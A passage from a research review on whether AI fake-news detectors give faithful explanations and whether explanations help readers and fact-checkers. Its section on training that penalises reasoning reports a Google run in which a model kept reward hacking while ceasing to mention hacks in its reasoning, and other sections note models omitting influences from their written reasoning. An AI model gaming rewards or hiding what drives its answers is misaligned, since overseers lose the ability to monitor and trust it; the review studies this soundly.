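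The study also found that when its method reported no hidden bias for a particular model and attribute, the reason in 83% of cases was that the model had cited the attribute in its written reasoning. Models therefore often disclose what influences them, but an auditor can't tell from the text alone when they haven't. None of the tasks involved news, but a developer could use the same method on a detector.

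### Altering the reasoning or the model

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers truncated the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If a detector still answers "false" after a tester deletes half of its reasoning, it apparently didn't need that half. The experiments' results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single test can't establish that a model is faithful in general.

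Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that such edits don't remove information from the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If a tester deletes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the model can still retrieve the fact. Added mistakes can mislead the tester in the opposite direction, because a model may follow an error in the text instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used. Tutek and colleagues call what these edits measure contextual faithfulness. They wanted to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning matches what the parameters contribute to the answer.

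Their method makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. The model first writes its reasoning, which a program splits into sentences. For each sentence, they adjust part of a fresh copy of the model so that it becomes less likely to write that sentence. They then ask the original and the altered copy for an answer without any written reasoning. The score for a step is

*p*(answer | original model) − *p*(answer | model after unlearning the step)

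where "answer" is the original model's answer. If the probability of "false" falls from 0.80 to 0.35, the step scores 0.45. Tutek and colleagues count the whole explanation as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

Unlearning a step might also change an answer by damaging the model more generally. With Llama 3 8B, unlearning made the targeted steps between 21% and 48% less likely on average, depending on the dataset. At least 95.7% of the model's answers to other questions in the same dataset stayed the same, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 points. So when an answer did change, the unlearned step was probably responsible.

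An answer that stays the same after unlearning is much harder to interpret. The explanation may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on faithfulness. In a separate study, people did not find the steps that most affected the model's answer particularly plausible as explanations. A developer who edits justifications to please readers might cut the sentences that reveal most about the model.

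They tested four small models on multiple-choice questions without supplying documents. This setup suits a detector that judges claims from memory, as REFLEX does. It suits a detector that searches the web less well, because that detector judges news its model never learned about, such as last night's council vote. Changing the retrieved council minutes is a more relevant test for that detector.

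### Training models to report what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues tried to train models to give more faithful explanations. They noted that the counterfactual and hint tests count only the insertions that changed the answer, so a model that repeated every word of the claim in its explanation would never fail. They instead used Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion scores 0, as does one that mentions none.

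Suppose a tester inserts a word into each of 100 claims, and half of the insertions change the verdict. If the explanations mention 40 of the 50 words that changed the verdict and 10 of the 50 that didn't, the correlation between changing the verdict and being mentioned is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict whether inserted words would change their own answers raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from almost nothing to over 0.66. Yet when the models explained their answers, they were still poor at mentioning the words they had correctly identified as influential.

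Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat responses that earn a reward. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. The best Phi-CCT score rose from near zero to 0.664, and a trained model reached 0.691 on questions from a dataset it had not trained on. If half the insertions had changed the answer and the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean that the explanations correctly mentioned or left out the insertion about 83% of the time. CLUE, which did not train models for faithfulness, reached at most 0.10 on a related but not strictly comparable measure.

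The models could have earned the reward by copying large parts of the question or by writing as little as possible. Cheah and colleagues looked for signs of both and concluded that neither explained the improvement. Still, a justification can mention a word without giving it as a reason. One that repeats "quietly" while restating the claim may get credit for disclosing an influence, although Arcuschin and colleagues would not count it as disclosure.

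The training carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After learning to report random inserted words, Llama also got somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion. Training on opinions did not help it report random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. A news detector that had learned to report inserted adjectives might therefore still fail to report its reliance on the outlet's reputation, the influence a publisher would most want to know about.

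Sun describes a different approach, which uses highlight explanations to guide the model as it writes its justification. This connects the justification to the words that affected the answer, but the justification can only be as faithful as the highlights.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

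According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

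In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning stopped the model from mentioning hacks. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

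A developer of news detectors could easily train a model to hide its reasons by mistake. Suppose reviewers mark down every justification that refers to a story's tone or the outlet's reputation, because these are poor reasons to call a story false. Training on their ratings would teach the detector to stop giving those reasons, but it could still use them. Similarly, the models that learned to keep gender out of their attention weights went on using it. A safer approach is to penalise verdicts that change with the outlet's name when the evidence stays the same, and not to train on how the model describes its reasoning.

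### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that many of these tests measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining how the model produced them. A developer could add a program to the detector to delete each word of a claim in turn and add a sentence to the explanation about any word whose deletion changes the verdict. The detector would then do well on the counterfactual test, even though the model that reached the verdict contributed nothing to the explanation.

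This kind of consistency is still valuable for many purposes, even though the objection is correct. A publisher contesting a "false" label would learn something important if told that the word "quietly" had changed the verdict, whichever program discovered it. Cheah and colleagues accept observable influence as a stand-in for the model's internal process, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat written reasoning as an output to monitor, without assuming that it describes the computation. Evidence about the model's internal process matters more for predicting how a detector will behave on stories unlike any in the test.

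The tests can also disagree about the same explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the unlearning test to reasoning that a hint test has classified as unfaithful, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the library example, the user's opinion and the lack of proof that the sale went through might both have pushed the detector towards "false". The justification would then give one real reason and omit the other.

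The results of both tests could be right, since the hint test checks whether the justification omits an influence and the unlearning test checks whether at least one stated step influenced the answer. But one step is a low standard, because readers who don't know that the detector deferred to a user's opinion will trust the verdict too much, even if everything in the justification influenced it. The unlearning test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes cases where the reasoning changed the answer.

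Two tests of the same models can give different impressions. Atanasova and colleagues found that rebuilding the input exposed far more unfaithful explanations on the common-sense task than on e-SNLI, but the gap was smaller in the counterfactual test. They conclude that researchers need a variety of tests.

A few researchers have begun to test the measures of faithfulness themselves. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, cites work by Zaman and Srivastava on whether these measures can identify good explanations. Sun's thesis proposes a framework for checking how reliable the measures are for chains of thought, including how contextual and parametric faithfulness interact when developers optimise a model. This matters for training because a model that improves on one measure may not improve on the other.

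Another study, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, is about how scores depend on the classifier that decides whether the reasoning mentions a hint. If a justification objects that "there was nothing secret about the sale", a search for "quietly" will miss it, while a language model acting as judge will probably count it as a mention. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no such paraphrases, but those explanations came from T5-base, which wrote short, formulaic sentences, and current models rephrase much more freely.

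Patil had DeepSeek-R1 sort 7,458 news items by topic and explain its choices, then compared the explanations with words that simple classifiers had identified as counting for or against each topic. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones. Patil says this doesn't directly test faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 may hardly have needed the supporting words, since its accuracy was 84.8% after they were removed, compared with 85.4% after random words were removed.

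A reported faithfulness score may also measure something else, because some fact-checking papers use "faithful" to mean consistency with the context, as Kong and colleagues do, or groundedness. The justification that the minutes don't prove a completed sale would do well by either standard, because it agrees with both the minutes and the verdict, but it would still fail the counterfactual test. Before relying on a score, a developer choosing a detector should therefore check whether the researchers changed the input, the reasoning or the model, or only compared the explanation with other text.

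## Experiments on whether explanations help readers

How faithful an explanation is may not predict whether it helps readers tell true stories from false ones, so researchers have to test this by giving people claims to judge and varying what the system shows them. They have mostly recruited members of the public through crowdsourcing sites, where people do short online tasks for pay. In some experiments, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 15 percentage points or more. In others, they made no measurable difference. When the explanation was wrong, participants sometimes did worse than chance.

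### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the most direct measure. Suppose a reader sorts 100 headlines into true and false and gets 60 right. The reader then sorts another 100, equally hard, with a detector that is right about 80 of them. The reader accepts 72 of the detector's 80 right verdicts and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting the other 6 wrong verdicts gives the right answer, and the reader gets 72 + 6 = 78 headlines right.

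The reader accepted 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejected 8 of the 80 right ones, or 10%. Researchers need both figures because anything that makes readers more suspicious can lower over-reliance but also lead them to reject more right verdicts. The overall agreement rate, 86 out of 100, doesn't show this because it counts agreement with right and wrong verdicts together.

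The reader gained 18 points with the detector's help, but would have gotten 80 answers right by accepting every verdict without reading the articles. A fair test of an explanation therefore compares it with a verdict alone and with no help. Several of the experiments below don't make both comparisons.

Other measures depend on what people report. Stated trust is how much participants say they trust the system, which may differ from how often they follow it. Perceived usefulness is how much they think the explanation helped. Intention to share is whether they say they would share the story. Researchers need to measure it separately from belief because people may share a story they doubt or not share one they believe.

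### Why a high rating is not enough

Interviews and questionnaires are an inexpensive way to evaluate explanations, but people can rate a system highly without judging news any better. Bunde, Kühl and Meske (2021), in *Fake or Credible?*, interviewed 13 people about a prototype screen that warns readers of possible fake news. The interviewees called its features useful and desirable, but the team had left building the detector itself for a later stage. Such interviews can help a designer choose a layout, but they can't show whether the finished tool would improve anyone's judgement.

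Ratings can even favour the system that misleads people, so a platform that relied on them could choose that system. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models substantially changed belief in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

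The same experiments show why sharing should be measured separately from belief. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after a model argued against a conspiracy but changed little after it argued for one, even though belief had risen. The models' arguments were meant to persuade people rather than explain a verdict, so these results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

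Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, measured usefulness and accuracy in the same people. In their first experiment, 213 US residents judged eight claims about COVID-19. Most of them then read an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged each claim again, while a control group got no explanation. Content explanations discussed the wording of the claim, and social explanations discussed the speaker and the setting. Some participants saw one of each, and the two explanations either agreed or conflicted.

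One true claim was that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. The content explanation cited the absolute word "No" and the passive voice as reasons to doubt the claim, although the sentence is in the active voice. The social explanation, by contrast, was that Andrew Cuomo, as governor of New York, would be expected to know the rules. Participants saw no separate verdict, but each explanation suggested either "true" or "false".

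| Explanation | Correct answers | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Participants rated the conflicting pairs as significantly more useful than either explanation alone. But they answered less accurately than people who saw a single explanation, and not significantly more accurately than people who saw none. A developer who had only the ratings would have concluded that the conflicting pairs were an improvement.

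Gong and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, since a conflicting pair always contains something that supports the reader's first opinion. They found no strong evidence that conflicting pairs caused more of this bias than other explanations did, because people in every group mostly kept their first answers. Still, if the group with agreeing pairs started out about as accurate as the control group, it must have changed at least a quarter of its answers. Ratings and results were similarly mismatched for the students who preferred LIME's explanations of machine-written text.

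### Highlights, charts and audio

*When classification accuracy is not enough* (Przybyła and Soto, 2021) presents a browser extension that scores the credibility of a news story and lets the reader explore the reasons for the score. Participants judged stories more accurately and more confidently after using it. The result is encouraging for the tool as a whole, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation rather than the score.

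In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared a fake news detector with and without explanations. Participants went through a queue of headlines, half of them true, to find 12 true stories to share. They could skip any story or report it as fake, and every headline came with a list of related articles. One group had no detector, and another saw the detector's verdict and confidence without explanations. Three more groups saw the verdict and confidence with word highlights from attention weights, charts of how much each article and source had contributed, or both. The researchers arranged the queue so that everyone with a detector saw one wrong verdict after every three right ones. They analysed data from 201 people.

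On average, 68.4% of the stories shared by people without a detector were true, compared with 75.1% for people who had the detector and all the explanations. This difference was borderline statistically significant. The group with all the explanations did not do significantly better than the group with bare verdicts, so the experiment provides little evidence that the explanations improved what people shared.

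Explanations also did not make the detector's verdicts easier to predict. For the last four stories, participants had to guess the verdict. They were right 62.2% of the time with all the explanations and 54.7% with highlights alone, but neither figure differed significantly from that of the group that saw only the verdicts. One participant said that they thought they understood the detector until they had to predict its verdicts, and that they then matched only about one in four.

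The word highlights reduced trust. People who saw only highlights followed the detector 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and estimated its accuracy at 46%. Mohseni and colleagues see this as a success, because people could tell from the highlights that the detector seemed to react to keywords, which kept them from trusting it too much. That would be a benefit if the highlights were faithful and people had rejected mainly the wrong verdicts.

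However, the published agreement rates don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The detector was just as accurate in this group as in the others, and all the groups underestimated it. Even the most trusting group put its accuracy at 59% on average, when it was 75%. Some people may have lost interest. Participants had to click to see a verdict, an unopened verdict counted as one they had not followed, and people with highlights clicked significantly less than people with all the explanations.

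*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim, 2023) reports an experiment with 180 participants on explanations such as highlights and examples. The explanations had limited effects on whether participants agreed with an automated fact-checker or intended to share the news. But they made participants' judgements more uniform, which suggests that participants were relying on them. More uniform judgements are an improvement only if the explanation is right, since otherwise more people make the same mistake. Participants also disagreed sharply about which explanations they liked.

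The format of an explanation seems to matter too. Robbemond (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making*, had 375 people rate the credibility of statements from 1 to 100. Five groups saw a system's assessment with an explanation as text, audio, graphics, graphics with text, or graphics with audio. Text and audio led to more accurate ratings than graphics, and adding either to graphics improved accuracy. People with explanations were also more accurate than the control group and agreed more with one another, much as in Lim's experiment. But the 80 people in the control group had no system, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that explanations add anything to an assessment alone. The comparison between formats is sounder because all five groups had the system's help.

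Even without an explanation, a label may do much to reduce the sharing of false stories. Robbemond describes an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which 1,512 people saw headlines, some with a notice that fact-checkers, news media, the public or an AI system disputed them. The notices made people less inclined to share false stories, and those citing fact-checkers worked best.

### When a written explanation is wrong

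Language models made it easy to give readers several fluent sentences instead of a chart. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with the passages a search engine might return. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others.

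The study had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages. The third saw a paragraph, generated by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) from those passages, on whether the claim was true and why. The fourth saw both the paragraph and the passages. The fifth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one giving reasons the claim was true and the other giving reasons it was false.

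People were right 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. ChatGPT's own answers were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would probably have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers.

The averages also conceal what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

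| What participants saw | Correct answers when ChatGPT was right | Correct answers when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

With a wrong explanation, people were right only 35% of the time, worse than guessing and 14 points worse than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

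When participants did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Readers could catch this mistake without knowing anything about Hughes, but an explanation with a false premise and sound logic would contain no such contradiction for them to notice.

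When ChatGPT was wrong, people given both the explanation and the passages were only 43% accurate, compared with 35% for people given the explanation alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's introduction, this combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but the paper's own test does not support that. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were evidently reading the passages, but they still did worse on the claims ChatGPT got wrong than people given the passages alone.

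### Hearing both sides

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, people who saw both arguments were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only the single explanation. When the single explanation was right, those figures were 73% and 87%. ChatGPT was usually right, so showing both sides lowered overall accuracy, which works out at about 69%.

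The method works best when the model can't make a good case for the wrong side. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by counting proposals for future missions as visits and by saying that 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". In other cases it argued for the same answer twice instead of arguing both sides, which participants took as a strong hint.

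The method fails when the model invents a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The supporting argument repeated this ranking, while the opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth. Both sounded equally sure, so a reader who couldn't check the ranking had no way to choose between them. Si and colleagues found that people mostly judged by which side seemed more convincing, so the method, like G-Defense, depends on the true side having the more convincing argument.

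The second experiment by Gong and colleagues suggests that conflicting explanations can do more harm than their first experiment showed. It involved 231 people from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and covered claims about COVID-19 and politics. Participants read one explanation and answered, then read a second that either agreed or conflicted with it and answered again. They were right 69% to 78% of the time when the explanations agreed, depending on the topic and the order, but only 22% to 35% of the time when the explanations conflicted.

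People without explanations were right 48% of the time about COVID-19 and 56% about politics. Gong and colleagues left this control group out of their statistical analysis and concluded only that conflicting explanations do not significantly improve accuracy. By these figures, people who saw conflicting explanations did much worse than the control group and worse than chance. Some participants wrote that the conflict had made them examine the claim more carefully, while others felt stuck or found support for what they already thought. Careful thought may not have helped much, because the explanations discussed only the wording and the speaker, whereas Si and colleagues' opposing arguments contained facts about the claim.

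Gong and colleagues recommend making the two explanations agree where possible. But the agreeing pairs in their study probably helped because they usually pointed to the right answer. In the full set of claims from which the researchers drew, GPT-4o's verdicts were right for only 44% of the claims with agreeing pairs. Participants could hardly have reached 69% to 85% accuracy by following pairs that were wrong that often, so the pairs they saw must have been right much more often. Two explanations that agree on a wrong answer might well mislead readers more than one would.

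One of their suggestions would also make explanations less faithful. If a content explanation and a social explanation conflict, they propose that the system could keep the one that matches the final verdict and adjust the other to fit. They acknowledge that this risks creating artificial coherence and making the system seem more certain than it should. It would also hide a disagreement that a careful reader would want to know about.

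### Evidence one click away

Reading ten long passages takes time, and most people don't follow links to sources, so *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing short evidence on the same screen. The participants were 208 native English speakers, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, who each saw the same eight claims from fact-checking websites in random order. Every claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Two boxes opened to show extracts from web documents.

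The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One group of 69 people saw an explanation of the verdict, which summarised or quoted the evidence for it. A second group of 70 saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, produced with the CLUE method, which pointed out agreements and conflicts that raised or lowered the model's certainty. The third group of 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong, and the model's certainty was high for two of those.

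One wrong verdict, given with 73% certainty, was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The first document said that most brands use bags containing some plastic, but that not all tea bags do. The explanation of the verdict quoted the statement about most brands and left out the exception, while the explanation of uncertainty quoted the exception. Readers given either explanation could find the exception by opening the document.

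Participants had to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people tended to read the evidence and ignore the system. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation | All |
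|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% | 64% |
| Perceived usefulness of explanation (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 | 4.93 |

Participants were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this, and neither kind of written explanation significantly increased over-reliance. Participants rated the explanations of the verdict as significantly more useful than the bare restatement, which is another case of better ratings without a measurable change in behaviour.

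Participants said they used the evidence most, citing it for 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation, 41% for the verdict and 31% for the certainty score. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one of the two documents. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which people clicked on linked sources between 22% and 28% of the time, and another in which they did so about 7% of the time, even for health questions. The experiment's most useful practical lesson is probably that short extracts on the same screen are much easier to check than a web page behind a link.

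People partly relied on the explanations instead of reading the evidence. The share who opened both documents for every claim fell from 83% without an explanation to just over half with one. This could save effort sensibly, since the explanations quoted the documents, but it could also be risky if an explanation leaves out the crucial sentence, as the one about tea bags did. In this experiment, people who read less evidence did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

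Participants also followed the certainty score, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. This did not help them because the researchers had designed the scores to be unrelated to correctness, but participants could not have known this. With a real detector, following the score would be a good strategy if the detector tended to be more certain when it was right.

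Stated trust was only a rough guide to behaviour. People who said they trusted the system used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Those with more trust also cited the explanations more and the evidence less. (The paper also gives negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict within each of the three groups. These can hardly be right alongside the positive overall figure, and probably describe use of the evidence instead.)

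### What the experiment can and can't show about evidence

Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence let people evaluate the system successfully. This is plausible, and several participants said they noticed that the verdict or the explanation did not match the documents. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts they would have accepted without it.

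The evidence was also unusually helpful. Some of the extracts came from fact-checks of the same claim and stated the answer. For example, the system wrongly rejected a claim that few parts of Northern Ireland have less woodland than Lagan Valley, but the second document said that this was "fair to say", so a reader who opened it could see that the verdict was doubtful. New claims often have no such document, and readers would have to compare partial or conflicting sources.

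Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from the documents so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and asked participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this. Some tried to work out the source from the style, and treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Outside an experiment, readers would usually see the source's name, which could help them reject a bad document but could also make them dismiss a good one from an outlet they dislike.

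The researchers edited the explanations by hand to make their structure consistent, match their lengths and add missing information. This made the comparison between the groups fairer, but an automated system would presumably produce less tidy text. The edited explanations still contained some mistakes. One misquotes a claim about 82% of gun owners as being about 18%, and another attributes statements to the wrong document.

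The answer options make over-reliance harder to interpret. Doing more research is a reasonable response whether the verdict is right or wrong, and it carried no penalty for participants. Someone who always chose it would have shown no over-reliance, but would not have learned whether any of the claims was true. The 35.7% therefore measures how often people were willing to publish a wrong verdict, not how often they believed it.

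The experiment used only eight claims, so the choice of claims could have greatly affected the results. The system's right and wrong verdicts were about different claims, and some of the gap between 73.4% and 35.7% may come from the topics of those claims rather than from people's ability to spot mistakes. For one claim, the published materials give the system's verdict as "true" in one place and "false" in another.

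The lack of a difference between explanations also calls for some caution, because Warren and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed smaller ones. People who saw explanations of uncertainty accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts than people who saw explanations of the verdict (32.1% versus 39.5%), but also fewer of the right ones. A difference of this size could be real and useful on a large platform, but it would take a bigger experiment to tell.

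### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers compared explanations with. Robbemond found a benefit over having no system at all, while Mohseni and colleagues found no significant benefit over a verdict alone. Both results could hold for the same detector if the verdict provides most of the help. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in reliance, but their control group already had a verdict, a certainty score and the evidence, so the explanation had little to add.

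The task also matters. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment had to answer "true" or "false" about claims that other people had written to fool them. They often knew nothing about the subject, so the explanation was the best information they had. Mohseni and colleagues let people skip any story they were unsure about, and Warren and colleagues let them ask for more research. People sided with a wrong explanation 65% of the time in Si and colleagues' experiment and used a wrong verdict 36% of the time in Warren and colleagues' experiment. We can't conclude from this difference that evidence cut over-reliance nearly in half, because many of the people who answered wrongly in the first experiment might have chosen more research if they could.

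The experiments differed in how easy their evidence was to use. Si and colleagues gave participants ten passages averaging 188 words, and in nearly a fifth of cases the passages lacked some of the information needed to judge the claim. Warren and colleagues gave people two extracts, some of which stated the conclusion. This difference may explain why adding evidence to a wrong explanation helped so little in the earlier experiment, while people in the later one seemed able to use evidence to catch mistakes.

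The accuracy of the system can reverse the result without any change in how people behave. If a system is right for a share *a* of the claims, the accuracy of its readers is

*a* · (accuracy when it is right) + (1 − *a*) · (accuracy when it is wrong)

The table applies this to the figures from Si and colleagues:

| System's accuracy | Readers with explanations | Readers with passages | Readers with only the claim |
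|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 57.4% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

Explanations beat passages only if the system is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so explanations and passages came out almost equal. An experiment in which half the verdicts are wrong, like the one by Warren and colleagues, makes over-reliance easier to study but is a poor guide to the average benefit of a system that is usually right. The 70% threshold assumes that people respond the same way at every level of accuracy, but someone who keeps noticing mistakes will probably become more careful, and someone who rarely sees one may stop checking.

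This gives some reason to expect better results from current models, which are right more often than GPT-3.5. But the participants who resisted GPT-3.5's wrong explanations often did so because the explanations contradicted themselves. If newer models contradict themselves less, readers may find their wrong explanations harder to recognise, even though they will see fewer of them. The experiments with written explanations by Si, Gong, Warren and their colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they don't show which effect is larger for the strongest models of 2026.

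## What professional fact-checkers need from explanations

Most participants in those experiments were members of the public, who judged a few claims and did not have to publish the results. Professional fact-checkers know how to research a claim and have to defend their verdicts in public. Warren and colleagues held hour-long video interviews with ten of them in June and July 2024. The interviewees worked in Argentina, India, Ireland, Nigeria, Poland, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe, and had between two and twelve years' experience. The researchers asked how they had checked a recent claim, which tools they used at each step and what they would want the tools to explain.

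### Choosing claims and weighing evidence

Fact-checkers find claims in popular social media posts and in tips from the public. Tips are especially useful for finding rumours on private messaging services such as WhatsApp. At one Nigerian organisation, journalists propose claims, and staff meet weekly to discuss which ones are spreading and can be checked. Six of the ten interviewees used AI tools to search social media or live debates for claims.

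Few of the fact-checkers wanted explanations from tools that suggest which claims to check. A bad suggestion does little harm, because a person still makes the decision. One Nigerian journalist had his own theory that a debate-monitoring tool from the British organisation Full Fact flagged figures and superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest". Warren and colleagues see a risk that such tools will add to existing biases in the choice of claims. An editor would have a better chance of noticing this if the tool listed the keywords and features behind its suggestions.

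The interviewees regarded finding evidence as the core of the job. They look for primary sources, such as court documents, official data and original footage. For a claim about migration, a Polish fact-checker would ask migration officials for figures rather than cite a newspaper's report of them. Fact-checkers also ask whether a dataset covers the right period, whether its methods are sound and whether anyone has altered the figures, and they compare sources. Automated systems mostly use secondary sources, such as news articles and Wikipedia, and assess each document separately. A fact-checker might therefore disregard a system's verdict if the explanation, however faithful, showed that the system had relied on a newspaper's summary.

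The fact-checkers used separate tools to work out where a photograph was taken, recognise faces and spot automated accounts. Six had bad experiences asking chatbots to find evidence. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, got wrong answers about public figures. Chatbots were more useful for sorting through material the fact-checkers supplied. The director of a Polish organisation, for instance, uploaded long files to ChatGPT and asked questions about them. Many tools worked poorly in languages other than English, and the Nigerian journalist said most could not understand African accents.

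At this stage, the interviewees wanted to know which terms the system had searched for, which sources it had checked, and why it considered a particular passage relevant and credible. An American journalist said that she would still open every link to make sure the source supported what the AI had written. A good explanation would make this manual check of groundedness quicker.

### Verdicts and confidence scores

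Several interviewees found it hard to explain how they reach a verdict. Some mentioned instinct, and an Indian fact-checker said that after almost six years his mind processed misinformation quite quickly. But other people also examine the work. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears, and the American journalist recalled repeating one check about seven times as the story went through new drafts. Some organisations publish a sentence or more instead of a label, to specify which part of a claim is wrong.

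The interviewees doubted that AI could judge complicated claims, but some relied on it to detect AI-generated images, audio and video, because people find these increasingly hard to recognise. Such detectors often return only a label and a percentage, such as 99.9%.

Fact-checkers had mixed opinions of these bare scores. The Indian fact-checker, who had been about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, felt more confident when the tool's result supported that suspicion. Others did not know how the tools calculated the scores, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker said that a 70% score without an explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for instance that the verdict depended on a report by a scientist with many retracted papers. Unlike a bare percentage, a reason like this gives a fact-checker something to investigate.

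Five interviewees dealt with doubtful results by comparing several tools or looking for better copies of a video. Using several tools helps if they make different mistakes, but tools trained on similar data may all be wrong about the same video.

Warren and two colleagues described explanations of the sources of uncertainty as unexplored. All three later worked with Sun on CLUE, which identifies agreements and conflicts in the evidence. CLUE meets part of the request, since it could show the Polish fact-checker that two reports disagree, but not that one report's author has a poor record.

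For manipulated video, another Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps and screenshots of the moments that looked wrong. She could then show readers a one-second clip in which the lips moved unnaturally. Such a clip can be evidence in itself, unlike a highlighted word in a news story, because readers can see the fault.

### Letting someone else repeat the check

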